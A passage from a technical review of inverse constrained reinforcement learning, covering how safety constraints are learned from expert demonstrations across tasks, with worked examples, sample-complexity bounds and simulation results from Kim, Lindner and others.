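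The threshold in the multi-task game is zero, whereas in the single-task game it was the expert's own cost. Kim and colleagues want the constraint to work even on tasks that nobody has demonstrated, where there is no expert cost to use as the threshold. Their guarantees for such tasks depend on how many tasks the learner has seen and which ones.

In the household example, the first step uses the washing recordings to discard any candidate that penalizes only the garden, but it keeps the carpet rule.

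The paper's theory allows negative costs, so a candidate that assigns a positive cost to the garden can still pass this filter if it assigns sufficiently negative costs elsewhere. If costs cannot fall below zero, a candidate passes only if it assigns zero cost everywhere an expert went. The neural networks in Kim and colleagues' experiments output values between 0 and 1, which corresponds to this stricter condition.

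### Why each task needs its own multiplier

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning one penalty to subtract from every task's reward, though simpler, can be impossible even when the learner knows all the rewards. The counterexample has one state and two actions, each with its own limit, so that only an even mix of the two is permitted. The result also holds with a single limit.

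Suppose action *a* has cost 1, action *b* has cost 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The reward for *b* is 0 in both tasks, and the reward for *a* is 1 in the first task and 2 in the second. In both tasks, the best permitted policy is to choose *a* half the time, which is as often as the limit allows.

With a penalty on the reward for *a* instead of the limit, an agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, since otherwise it does better by always choosing the better one. The penalty has to be exactly 1 in the first task and exactly 2 in the second to make them equally good, so no shared penalty can do this in both tasks.

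| Shared penalty on *a* | First task (reward 1) | Second task (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every mix is equally good | always *a*, twice the permitted cost |
| 1.5 | never *a*, earning 0 where 0.5 was available | always *a*, twice the permitted cost |
| 2 | never *a*, earning 0 where 0.5 was available | every mix is equally good |

With separate multipliers, the cost function stays the same in both tasks, and λ settles around 1 in the first and around 2 in the second. At exactly those values the agent is still indifferent between all mixes, so the multiplier alone does not produce the even mix. Kim and colleagues' constrained learner therefore returns a policy chosen at random from all those it passed through while adjusting λ. The policy always takes *a* when λ is slightly too low and never takes it when λ is slightly too high, and over time the updates balance the two.

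The impossibility depends on the limit allowing some use of *a*. If the limit were zero, any penalty above 2 would keep the agent away from *a* in both tasks. A shared penalty can therefore work for some hard constraints, as long as it is larger than any reward the agent could get by breaking them. It fails for soft constraints when people go all the way up to the limit.

Lindner and colleagues also tested shared penalties in simulation. In one variant, the learner was given the reward of every demonstrated task and had to learn only the common penalty, so it had the same information as Kim and colleagues' method. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells, neither this variant nor two others learned safe policies. At a simulated road junction, where crashes also reduced the reward, policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but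 ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward. They think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Their own method builds a convex set of safe policies and does not need the rewards.

### Speed and position limits for a simulated ant

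Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task game on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that is rewarded for moving along the x-axis. One test limited its speed to at most 0.75. The other required its position to satisfy 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which keeps it on one side of a slanted line and forces it to veer away from the most rewarded direction. They created an expert for each test by training a policy with the true constraint, and recorded 20 runs. The learner then had to infer the constraint from these recordings and the reward. Its candidates were linear functions of velocity alone or of position alone, so the type of constraint was fixed in advance.

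Kim and colleagues wrote their own version of Chou and colleagues' method as a baseline. The results are averages over three random seeds. A positive number in the last column means the learner broke the true constraint more than the expert did.

| Limit and method | Error in the constraint | Reward relative to expert | True cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, game after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
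| Position, game after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, version of Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, game after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, game after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, version of Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, both learned limits were almost exactly right. On the position task, the learner earned more reward than the expert and was safer. On the speed task, it earned slightly more and broke the limit slightly more, by a total of 22 over a run of about a thousand steps. Some of the extra reward may therefore have come from the extra speed.

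The baseline is quite different from the method Chou and colleagues designed. Their hit-and-run sampling is not feasible for a robot with a 30-dimensional state and runs of more than 1,000 steps. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a reinforcement learner that explores widely from a copy of the expert, and kept the runs with higher reward than the expert's. They also replaced the integer program with the regression that their own method uses. The experiment therefore mostly compares estimating the constraint once with estimating it repeatedly. The speed results are consistent with this, since the game's error after one round (0.249) is almost the same as the baseline's (0.246). But on the position task, the game already did much better than the baseline after one round. Neither result shows how the original method would compare on the short, low-dimensional paths for which it has guarantees.

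Kim and colleagues repeated the test with experts made worse by random noise added to their actions at every step. The learner no longer recovered the exact limits, but it still found policies that earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. The theorem predicts this result for an expert who is safe but not optimal.

Training required several steps that are not part of the theory. Early candidate constraints can be so poor that the expert's cost under them is extremely low, and a policy held to that threshold learns nothing. The researchers therefore began with a looser threshold and gradually tightened it to the expert's cost. They started each policy as a copy of the expert's behaviour. They also gave it the constraint's current value as an extra input, which they found crucial for training under a constraint.

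### Ten goals in a maze

In the multi-task experiment, the ant moves through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. It can walk through the walls, but each step inside them incurs a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks has its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column, and the ant starts at the top left or bottom left. The reward increases as the ant gets closer to the goal, so the reward alone favors going through the walls. The learner receives expert recordings for all ten tasks but never observes the true costs.

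Within one round the learned policies matched the experts' reward and cost across the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also compared four ways of learning the walls: from one task alone, from ten separate classifiers with their outputs averaged, from the same ten with the highest output taken for each cell, and from all ten tasks together. They print the resulting maps cell by cell, and counting the cells gives these figures:

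| Constraint learned from | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) | Overlap with the true walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 | 71% |
| Ten classifiers, averaged | 16 | 6 | 69% |
| Ten classifiers, highest output | 33 | 10 | 52% |
| All ten tasks together | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overlap is the number of cells that are walls on both maps divided by the number that are walls on either. All four maps contain all 36 true wall cells, so the only errors are cells wrongly marked as walls. The ant could not reach seven of the ten goals without violating the constraint learned from one task. The map from all ten tasks has no errors, although Kim and colleagues describe the result more cautiously as an approximate recovery of the maze.

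The averaged map gets the right-hand column partly wrong. The lower goals can only be reached safely by going down this column, so six experts pass through the fifth cell from the top, five through the sixth and four through the seventh. The averaged map marks the fifth and sixth cells as free and everything from the seventh down as wall. We would expect this if each classifier treats cells its own expert never visited as walls and the average follows the majority. Taking the highest output is worse, because a single classifier is then enough to mark a cell as wall.

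Kim and colleagues do not report results for the opposite rule, which marks a cell as free if any one classifier does. That rule is closest to the principle that one safe crossing shows that a place is allowed. It might also mark real walls as free, but without results for it, the experiment does not establish that joint training beats every way of combining separate classifiers.

### How the practical update weighs the tasks

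The experiments do not follow the theory's no-regret rule exactly. Kim and colleagues train a neural network on places the learner visited, labelled 1, and places the experts visited, labelled −1. The network minimises the squared error, so its ideal output for any place is the average label there, except that it cannot output negative numbers. The ideal output is therefore 1 where only the learner goes, and 0 where both go equally often or only the experts go. To draw the maze, the researchers marked a cell as wall if the average output there exceeded 0.5.

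With a single task, the network can learn walls that don't exist. A learner that walks straight through a real wall also crosses free cells on the far side. If the expert for that task takes another route, the network has no evidence to distinguish those free cells from the wall. Experts with other goals provide that evidence when they walk through the free cells.

The garden shows how much such evidence counts. Suppose all tasks contribute the same number of recordings, and a robot with some randomness in its policy crosses the garden on 27% of its trips with the post. From the post alone, the average label for the garden is 1, a clear ban. Now add the washing, for which both robot and expert always cross the garden. The average falls to

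(0.27 + 1 − 1) / (0.27 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.12,

well below the cut-off. But if the household has eight errands like the post, for which the garden is a detour, the robot's occasional detours add up to 8 × 0.27 = 2.16 and the average becomes 2.16 / 4.16 ≈ 0.52. The garden is forbidden again, even though people cross it every time they fetch the washing.

The filter in the formal algorithm would prevent this, because one expert with a positive cost is enough to eliminate a candidate, regardless of the number of other tasks. The description of the practical version mentions only the regression. The practical version also weights all data equally because this simpler scheme performed well enough, although the multipliers would in principle give some tasks more influence than others. This did no visible harm in the maze, but it could in a household where most errands avoid the garden.

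### Limits of the evidence

The maze experiment is easier than it sounds because a planner computes which of the maze's 100 cells to pass through, and a controller moves the ant's legs using policies that have each learned to walk in one compass direction. The experiment therefore tests whether the game can learn a map of forbidden positions, but not whether the method can learn a shared constraint while training a separate neural policy from scratch for each task. The evaluation uses the same ten tasks as the demonstrations, so it provides no direct evidence about new goals.

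All the experiments are in simulation, and the experts are trained policies. Kim and colleagues mention off-road driving as a possible real application. The learner is given the reward for every task, which it usually would not have in a home or on a road. The theory assumes the experts' average costs are known exactly, while the experiments estimate them from 20 runs. Computing time is another obstacle because the algorithm solves a constrained problem for every task in every round. Ten tasks and five rounds require solving fifty such problems, each of which can take longer than ordinary reinforcement learning.

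Other researchers have since used the game. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the multi-task version for control. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, adapt the game to rules about the order of events, such as staying away from a blue area until the agent has reached a green one. A cost function that depends only on the current position and action cannot express this rule, because neither shows whether the agent has already been to the green area.

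Their version replaces the cost function with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "until". A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate formulas, searches for one that all the expert recordings satisfy and that as many of the learner's earlier runs as possible violate. The policy receives an extra input that tracks the agent's progress through the rule. In practice the game runs for only four or five rounds and is often unstable, so Cho and colleagues keep the formula whose policy acts most like the expert rather than the last one found.

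Cho and colleagues compared their method with Kim and colleagues' method and four others, giving all of them the features that the true rules depend on. In new surroundings, the other methods broke the rules in more than 85% of runs, except for one method on one task. Cho and colleagues' method did better but was still unreliable. On a task of fitting a peg into a tilted hole, it broke the rule in 63.3% of runs, though a single bad step was enough to count a run as a violation and most violations were small. The researchers attribute the violations partly to the multiplier, which treats the rule as a soft constraint and lets the policy trade small violations for reward.

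## How many tasks, and which, are enough

Kim and colleagues recovered the walls of their maze from ten tasks, but they tested the learned constraint on the same ten. Whether ten would be enough for an eleventh depends on the learner's purpose. The learner may need to recover the true constraint everywhere, including places no task has led to yet, or it may only need to behave safely on tasks like those it was trained on. Kim and colleagues give a condition for each aim.

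### Recovering the whole constraint

A policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The cost function is the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary of the permitted policies. A learner can locate this boundary from enough experts whose policies lie exactly on it, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane. Kim and colleagues' lemma requires one distinct optimal expert for each state-action pair, none of them a mixture of the others, so a maze with 100 cells and four moves needs 400 experts.

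How often an agent leaves a cell is determined by how often it starts or arrives there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as one equation per state. In the maze, these 100 equations reduce the 400 dimensions to 300, so 300 well-placed experts would fix the boundary. It isn't enough that no expert is a mixture of the others, because the four corners of a square meet that condition and still lie in one plane.

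Even then, the cost function is not unique up to scaling, contrary to the lemma. For any function η that assigns a number to each state, we can add η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] to the cost, where s′ is the next state. This changes every policy's total cost by the same amount, so adjusting the threshold keeps the same policies permitted. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

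The lemma also counts an expert only if some policy that the constraint rules out would earn more reward. The expert must also stay away from the other edges of the policy space, which means taking every move in every cell at least occasionally. An expert that maximises reward exactly rarely does that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's optimality conditions imply that, for it to do so, the task's reward would have to be a multiple of the cost, apart from terms like the one above, as with a reward for speed under a speed limit. An expert with an entropy bonus takes every move occasionally anyway.

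For a hard constraint like the maze's walls, no safe expert can qualify, because safe experts never enter a wall. The figure of 400 therefore does not apply to the maze experiment. There, one safe walk can show that many cells are not walls, and if an expert passed up a shortcut, that is evidence that it crosses walls.

### Experts who are never tempted

Suppose someone in the household takes the rubbish out through the back door, and the best route goes nowhere near the carpet. They would take that route whether or not there was a rule about the carpet. The recording therefore shows that the back door is allowed but provides no evidence about the carpet, and neither would a thousand more recordings like it.

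Yue, Li and Liu (2024) prove a general version of this in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If some action that the expert never takes would earn more reward, the expert's expected cost must equal the threshold, because otherwise the expert could sometimes have taken that action without exceeding it. If no such action exists, we can't infer where the threshold lies. Like the filter of Zhang and colleagues, their method therefore counts only improvements on the expert as violations. It aims to recover the whole set of cost functions that fit the expert, not a single one.

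The informative tasks are thus the ones in which obeying the rule lowers the expert's reward. But when the reward is uncertain, these tasks make it harder to infer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by studying the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. In their example, an expert with an entropy bonus chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a limit, the expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a limit holds it to 75%. Any reward advantage above about 1.1 leads to the same 75%, so the demonstrations reveal the limit but not whether the advantage is 2 or 200. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows every reward.

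### Behaving safely on similar tasks

Kim and colleagues' other condition is statistical. It treats each demonstrated task as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, such as the chores that come up in a household, and assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution. For a candidate constraint *c*, let V(c) be the extra cost of the learner compared with the expert, averaged over all tasks that could come up:

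V(c) = E[ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

The learner can only average over the *K* tasks it has seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far this average is likely to be from V(c). If costs lie between 0 and 1 and a run has *T* steps, the chance of an error of ε per step or more is at most

2 exp(−2K(εT)² / (2T)²) = 2 exp(−Kε²/2).

The estimate has to be good for every candidate at once, so we multiply this chance by the number of candidates, |F|. Requiring the result to be at most δ gives

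K ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|F|/δ).

The paper states the bound only up to a constant factor. With the constants from its proof, the numbers are as follows.

| Candidate constraints | Confidence | Error per step | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1 | about 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 | about 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.1 | about 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.01 | about 212,000 |

Greater precision requires many more tasks, while extra candidates or higher confidence add only a few. If costs can run from −1 to 1, as the paper's theory allows, their range doubles and every figure in the last column is four times larger.

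The theorem for unseen tasks builds on this estimate. Besides independent draws, it assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, that the experts satisfy it on average over tasks, and that under every candidate at least one policy has an expected cost of zero or less. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the constraints that the algorithm passes through produces policies which, averaged over new tasks,

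- exceed the experts' true cost by at most ε̄T + 3εT, where ε̄ is the average regret of the game, and
- earn at most 2εT less reward than the experts.

One εT in the cost bound comes from estimating V(c) with a limited number of tasks. The remaining 2εT, and the loss of reward, come from the filter that discards every candidate under which a recorded expert's total cost is positive. With enough tasks, a candidate that passes the filter forbids the expert's behaviour on at most a fraction ε of new tasks, and the damage on each of those is at most 2T. The theorem therefore also limits how over-conservative the constraint can be, which the single-task theorem does not.

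The assumption that experts are safe on average looks too weak for this filter, because one expert may still exceed the true limit on a particular task. The filter would then discard the true constraint, and the regret term would no longer be guaranteed to shrink as the game goes on. The argument requires every recorded expert to be safe.

### Ten tasks against two thousand

The theorem cannot explain why ten tasks were enough in the maze. With K = 10, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, it bounds the error at 1.46 per step. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1 per step, so the bound rules nothing out.

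Ten tasks may still be enough. The bound gives a number that is sufficient for any distribution of tasks and any set of 1,000 candidates, and many problems need far fewer. The proof's method also asks for more tasks than necessary. With 1,000 candidates, it needs about 530 tasks to ensure with 95% confidence that surviving candidates forbid the expert's behaviour on at most 10% of new tasks. A candidate that forbids the expert's behaviour on more than 10% of tasks survives *K* independent tasks with a probability below 0.9^K, and a sharper calculation using this fact shows that 94 tasks are enough.

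The maze was also unusual because its ten tasks covered every goal in the right-hand column rather than being a random sample. That left no new goals in the column to test.

Even where the guarantee applies, it can be weak. In a run of 1,000 steps with an error of 0.1 per step, it allows an average extra cost of 300, plus regret, when a robot could incur at most 1,000. Reducing the 300 to 10 would take about 1.9 million tasks.

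The guarantee is also only an average over tasks. The average extra cost can be 10 even if the robot does 99 chores out of 100 perfectly and incurs the maximum cost at every step of the hundredth. Chores on which the robot is safer than the expert can offset others on which it is more dangerous. If a household recorded only its weekday chores, the guarantee doesn't cover a birthday party, because the party's tasks come from a different distribution.

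Direct tests on new tasks are scarce. Cho and colleagues tried constraints from Kim and colleagues' method in new surroundings, but the true rules concerned the order of events, so the true constraint was not among the candidates. The test shows what can happen in that case, but not how many tasks are enough when the candidates include the true constraint.

### When the learner sets the tasks

Random tasks are an inefficient way to learn constraints because many of them give the demonstrator no reason to break one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how much faster a learner can be if it designs the tasks itself. They split a person's reward into two parts, θ + R. θ is the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to pedestrians, while R is specific to the task, such as parking the car. The learner knows R and has to find θ, which assigns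 each state a value between −1 and 1. Since a large enough R can outweigh θ, θ is not a strict limit and has the weaknesses of a shared penalty, but the way the learner finds it is instructive.

The learner sets up a task in which a person starts in some state and can either stay there for a bonus R or move to a neutral state worth zero. Suppose standing on the carpet is worth −0.6 to the person.

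- With no bonus, the person leaves, so θ is at most 0.
- With a bonus of 0.5, the person still leaves, so θ is at most −0.5.
- With 0.75, the person stays, so θ is at least −0.75.
- With 0.625, the person stays again, so θ is between −0.625 and −0.5.

Each answer halves the range, and seven tasks determine the value to within 0.01. The learner can run this search for all states in parallel, so the number of tasks does not grow with the size of the environment.

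Such a search could in principle distinguish a dislike from a limit by varying the reward, since people would set aside only a dislike for a large enough bonus. However, the model cannot represent a limit because it caps the penalty at 1. The search also requires an environment where the learner can place people anywhere and offer them any reward.

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that has to take tasks as they come, in any order, even one chosen to trip it up. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one, and this counts as a mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every value of θ still possible, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each mistake cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses what is left in a new, smaller one. If θ has *d* unknown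 numbers, the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

For a maze of 100 cells, with one value per cell and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 119,000. If θ depends on only three features, such as speed or noise, it is about 130. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d*, so describing the shared part with few features matters more than using a clever learning algorithm.

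Unlike Kim and colleagues' theorem, this bound holds no matter where the tasks come from. But someone has to check the robot's policy on every task, and the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity. It also doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds θ, because if the same task keeps coming up, the learner just repeats the demonstration.

In an intermediate case, the learner can choose the rewards but not the surroundings. Some parts of θ may then be impossible to recover. If every route through the house passes a squeaky door exactly once, the learner can't find out how much the person minds the squeak, whatever rewards it chooses. Amin and colleagues show that the learner can recover θ if the available policies differ from each other in every direction, and that its estimate is more accurate the more widely they differ.

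### Varying the surroundings

Another way to get informative demonstrations is to keep the reward the same and change the environment. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study experts who share one unknown reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. They assume that each expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. One expert is not enough to determine the reward, but two can determine it up to an added constant, and a calculation on their transition probabilities and discount factors shows whether a given pair does. In a 100-cell grid, two experts were enough when the outcomes of their moves differed in how random they were.

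In some environments, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is the case whenever the state includes something that evolves regardless of what the agent does, such as the wind. A person may prefer a north wind, but since they cannot influence it, the preference never shows in their behaviour. The learner often does not need to know about the preference, because it cannot influence the wind either. In a windy grid with 400 states, they inferred a reward from four experts, each with a different pattern of winds, and found that further experts added no information. The reward was wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a pattern that none of the experts had faced.

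How much the learner has to identify therefore depends on how much may change later. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned under known constraints must be identified up to a constant if it has to work for every small change in the dynamics and every possible threshold. Both results concern rewards, and neither establishes how many tasks are needed to learn a constraint.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

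*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies task selection to learning constraints. Its method, GP-ACL, searches for a hidden obstacle by choosing the start and goal of a new demonstration in each round. It represents the obstacle with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate at every point.

1. The learner finds the points where the demonstrated paths touch the obstacle, using the KKT conditions, and fits the model to them. The rest of each path does not enter the model.
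2. It draws several plausible obstacles from the model. On the surface of each, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
3. It picks starts and goals such that the shortest safe path between them should press against the obstacle near that point.
4. It requests demonstrations for these starts and goals and adds them to the data.

The right placement in the third step depends on whether the obstacle curves outwards or inwards at that point. Because this is unknown, the learner requests one demonstration suited to each case.

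The experiments compared GP-ACL with a learner that picked starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points each learner misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated robot | GP-ACL | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 0.81% | 5.77% |

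For the unicycle, most of the difference lay close to the obstacles' edges, where a robot taking the shortest path will go. The researchers report that GP-ACL also did better on a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and on real hardware. They give no percentages for the arm because it is hard to sample test points evenly in seven dimensions.

These results depend on a demonstrator that behaves as the learner expects. An optimiser produced the demonstrations, always minimising the same known measure of path length. A person would have to efficiently perform tasks whose only purpose is to skirt an obstacle. Some of the requested starting points might also be unsafe, because in the experiments the learner required a probability of only 0.55, and in one case 0.3, that a chosen start or goal lay outside the obstacle.

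## Building a safe set when the goals are unknown

Most of the methods so far compare what a person did with something that would have earned more reward, so they require knowing the person's goal. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs neither the demonstrators' rewards nor a model of how the environment responds to actions. It assumes that every demonstration was safe, though the demonstrators may have different goals and may pursue them poorly. It treats the demonstrated behaviours and every mixture of them as safe, and rules out everything else.

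### From recordings to linear constraints

The learner starts with a list of features, each of which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every state and action. For a car, the features might be speed and closeness to other cars. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect to collect:

f(π) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the totals into averages between 0 and 1, which are easier to read. The central assumption is that every true cost is a weighted sum of the features, c(s, a) = φ · f(s, a), with weights φ unknown to the learner. The expected cost of a policy is then φ · f(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally safe.

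The method has four steps.

1. For each demonstrator, average the features over the recorded runs to estimate f(π). Each demonstrator becomes a point.
2. Take the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.
3. Find the flat faces of the hull with a standard algorithm called Quickhull. Each face gives a linear inequality, which is a cost function with a threshold.
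4. Given a new reward, use constrained reinforcement learning to find the best policy that satisfies all the inequalities.

Suppose three people drive through the same town, and their average speed *x* and closeness *y* come out at (0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5). The hull is a triangle, and its sides give three constraints:

- x − 4y ≤ −0.2
- x + y ≤ 0.8
- y − 4x ≤ −0.7

A policy at (0.4, 0.25) satisfies all three constraints. It matches a mixture of 30% of the first driver, 43% of the second and 27% of the third. The learner rejects a policy at (0.1, 0.05) because it breaks the first and last constraints, even though it is slower than any of the drivers and keeps further away from other cars. Someone who knew that speed and closeness are dangerous would accept this policy, but the learner has no information about which direction is unsafe, so it can't rule out that the town has a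 minimum speed.

The three inequalities mark the edge of what the demonstrations show to be safe. The town's actual rules are different, and might simply be x ≤ 0.7 and y ≤ 0.6.

### Why mixtures of safe policies are safe

The proof takes one line. Let c be any true cost with threshold ξ, and let π be a policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators', with weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to one. Then

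J(π, c) = φ · f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ φ · f(πᵢ) = Σᵢ λᵢ J(πᵢ, c) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξ = ξ.

The inequality requires only that each demonstrator stay within the threshold. The same argument applies to every linear cost at once, so the learner doesn't need to know the number of constraints or their thresholds.

A policy with the required averages always exists, because the agent could pick one demonstrator at random before each run and copy that person throughout. Picking a demonstrator is not necessary, because *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of constrained decision processes, proves that a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy. In each state it chooses an action with probability ρ(s, a) / ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in that state. Averaging the demonstrators' action probabilities would give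 the wrong answer. If one driver spends 30% of the time at a junction and always turns left there, while another spends 10% and always turns right, an even mixture of the two has to turn left three times out of four, rather than half the time.

### Why the learner cannot safely accept more

Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is maximal, meaning that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Because the hull is convex, a flat boundary can always separate it from any point outside. That boundary could be the true constraint, in which case every demonstrator would be safe, as observed, and the point outside would be unsafe. For example, a minimum average speed of 0.15 would make (0.1, 0.05) unsafe and is consistent with all three recordings.

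An extra assumption can enlarge the safe set. If the learner knew that more speed and more closeness could only increase the cost, any policy at or below a demonstrated point on both features would be safe, so (0.1, 0.05) would be allowed.

Assuming that the demonstrators are exactly optimal also lets the learner mark some policies as certainly unsafe. Lindner and colleagues separate these from an undecided region, where the data fit either answer. For example, if the point (0.8, 0.15) were safe, every mixture of it with the first and third drivers would be safe too, and the second driver's point would lie strictly inside that larger triangle. But someone who maximises a reward that is linear in the features never ends up strictly inside the safe set, unless they have no preference at all, because they could always gain a little more by moving towards the edge. So either (0.8, 0.15) is unsafe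 or no policy can achieve it.

The same argument applies to (0.1, 0.05), which would put the first driver's point strictly inside a triangle. If the drivers are perfectly optimal and this slow, distant policy is physically possible, it must be forbidden. That contradicts the assumption that a policy can be forbidden only for speed or closeness. So if someone can drive at (0.1, 0.05), one of the two assumptions is wrong, more likely the one that the first driver is perfectly optimal. CoCoRL's guarantee holds either way because it relies on neither assumption.

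### How quickly the set fills up

A hull around three points may cover only a small part of what is allowed, but it grows as demonstrations are added. Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are optimal and that their goals are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They prove that, as the number of demonstrations increases, the chance that the learner loses any reward on a new goal from that distribution falls to zero.

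The true safe set is a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and we can assume that an optimal demonstrator chooses one of the corners. The learner loses reward on a new goal only if no one has yet demonstrated the corner that goal leads to. Let p be the probability that a random goal leads to a particular corner. The chance that *k* demonstrations all miss this corner and the next goal leads to it is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. With N corners, the chance of a loss is therefore at most N/(ek).

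If the safe set is a box, the number of demonstrations this calculation gives rises steeply with the number of features. A box in four dimensions has 16 corners, and 118 demonstrations are enough to bring the chance of a loss below 5%. A box in twenty dimensions has about a million corners, and the same calculation gives 7.7 million demonstrations. A household whose chores lead to only a few corners would need far fewer. Corners that no goal leads to never enter the hull, but the learner loses nothing by leaving them out.

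A similar theorem covers noisy demonstrators, who favour policies with higher reward but do not always choose the best one. Every corner then has some chance of appearing, though it may be tiny. However, demonstrators who are safe but consistently timid limit the learned set. If nobody ever drives faster than 0.3, the set stops at 0.3, no matter how many recordings the learner has.

All this assumes that the feature expectations are known, but the learner has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. With enough runs per demonstrator, there is a high probability that no policy in the estimated set exceeds a true limit by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality gives an estimate of the number of runs needed. With *m* constraints, *k* demonstrators and each run's average costs between 0 and 1, ln(mk/δ) / (2ε²) runs from each demonstrator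 are enough for a probability of 1 − δ. For four constraints, 200 demonstrators, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,940 runs each. A kitchen robot may see each goal pursued only once. If the results depend heavily on chance, a single lucky run can then push a corner of the hull further out than the person's usual behaviour would justify.

### Inverse reinforcement learning can permit unsafe policies

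Lindner and colleagues prove that, in some constrained problems, every reward function that makes the expert optimal also makes some unsafe policy optimal. So although it would be simpler to handle unknown goals by inferring a reward from each demonstration, that reward may not capture the limits, even when there is only one task.

A version of the two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how a reward inferred without a limit can lead an agent to break that limit. An agent starts on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in the rest, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay for no points or cross to the right for one point, but it may cross in at most 20% of all runs. The best permitted policy therefore crosses in a quarter of the runs that start on the left. An agent that only maximises reward mixes two actions only if they are equally good,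 so a reward that explains this behaviour without the limit must make staying and crossing equally good. Crossing every time is then just as good, and an agent trained on the inferred reward may do that, which would mean crossing in 80% of all runs, four times the limit.

This depends on an expert who maximises reward exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the gap closes if the objective includes an entropy bonus, or any other strictly convex regulariser, and some policy stays strictly within the limits. The constrained problem then has a unique best policy, which is also the unique best policy of an unconstrained problem with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward. In the example, with a bonus of standard size, a value of −1.10 for crossing makes the agent cross exactly a quarter of the time.

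The repaired reward works only in the situation it came from. If the agent starts on the left in every run, it still crosses a quarter of the time, which now exceeds the 20% limit. The reward also may not work for new goals, because no single penalty can replace a constraint across tasks.

### Grid worlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of learning a shared penalty in the same simulations. The first learned the penalty with known rewards. The second averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration, which was meant to cancel out the goals and leave the shared limits. The third split each inferred reward into a task-specific part and a common penalty. In the grid worlds, over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL's policies were safe, while those of all three alternatives were not.

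The simulated road junction experiment used only five seeds. CoCoRL learned constraints that led to safe driving, but it took about 200 demonstrations before the policies also earned high returns. This is what the theory predicts, since a shortage of demonstrations reduces the learner's reward but not its safety.

The more demanding tests changed the conditions between learning and use. In one, the car learned from drivers who turned left or right, and the car then had to go straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones. The learned constraints transferred safely in both cases, unlike the learned penalties.

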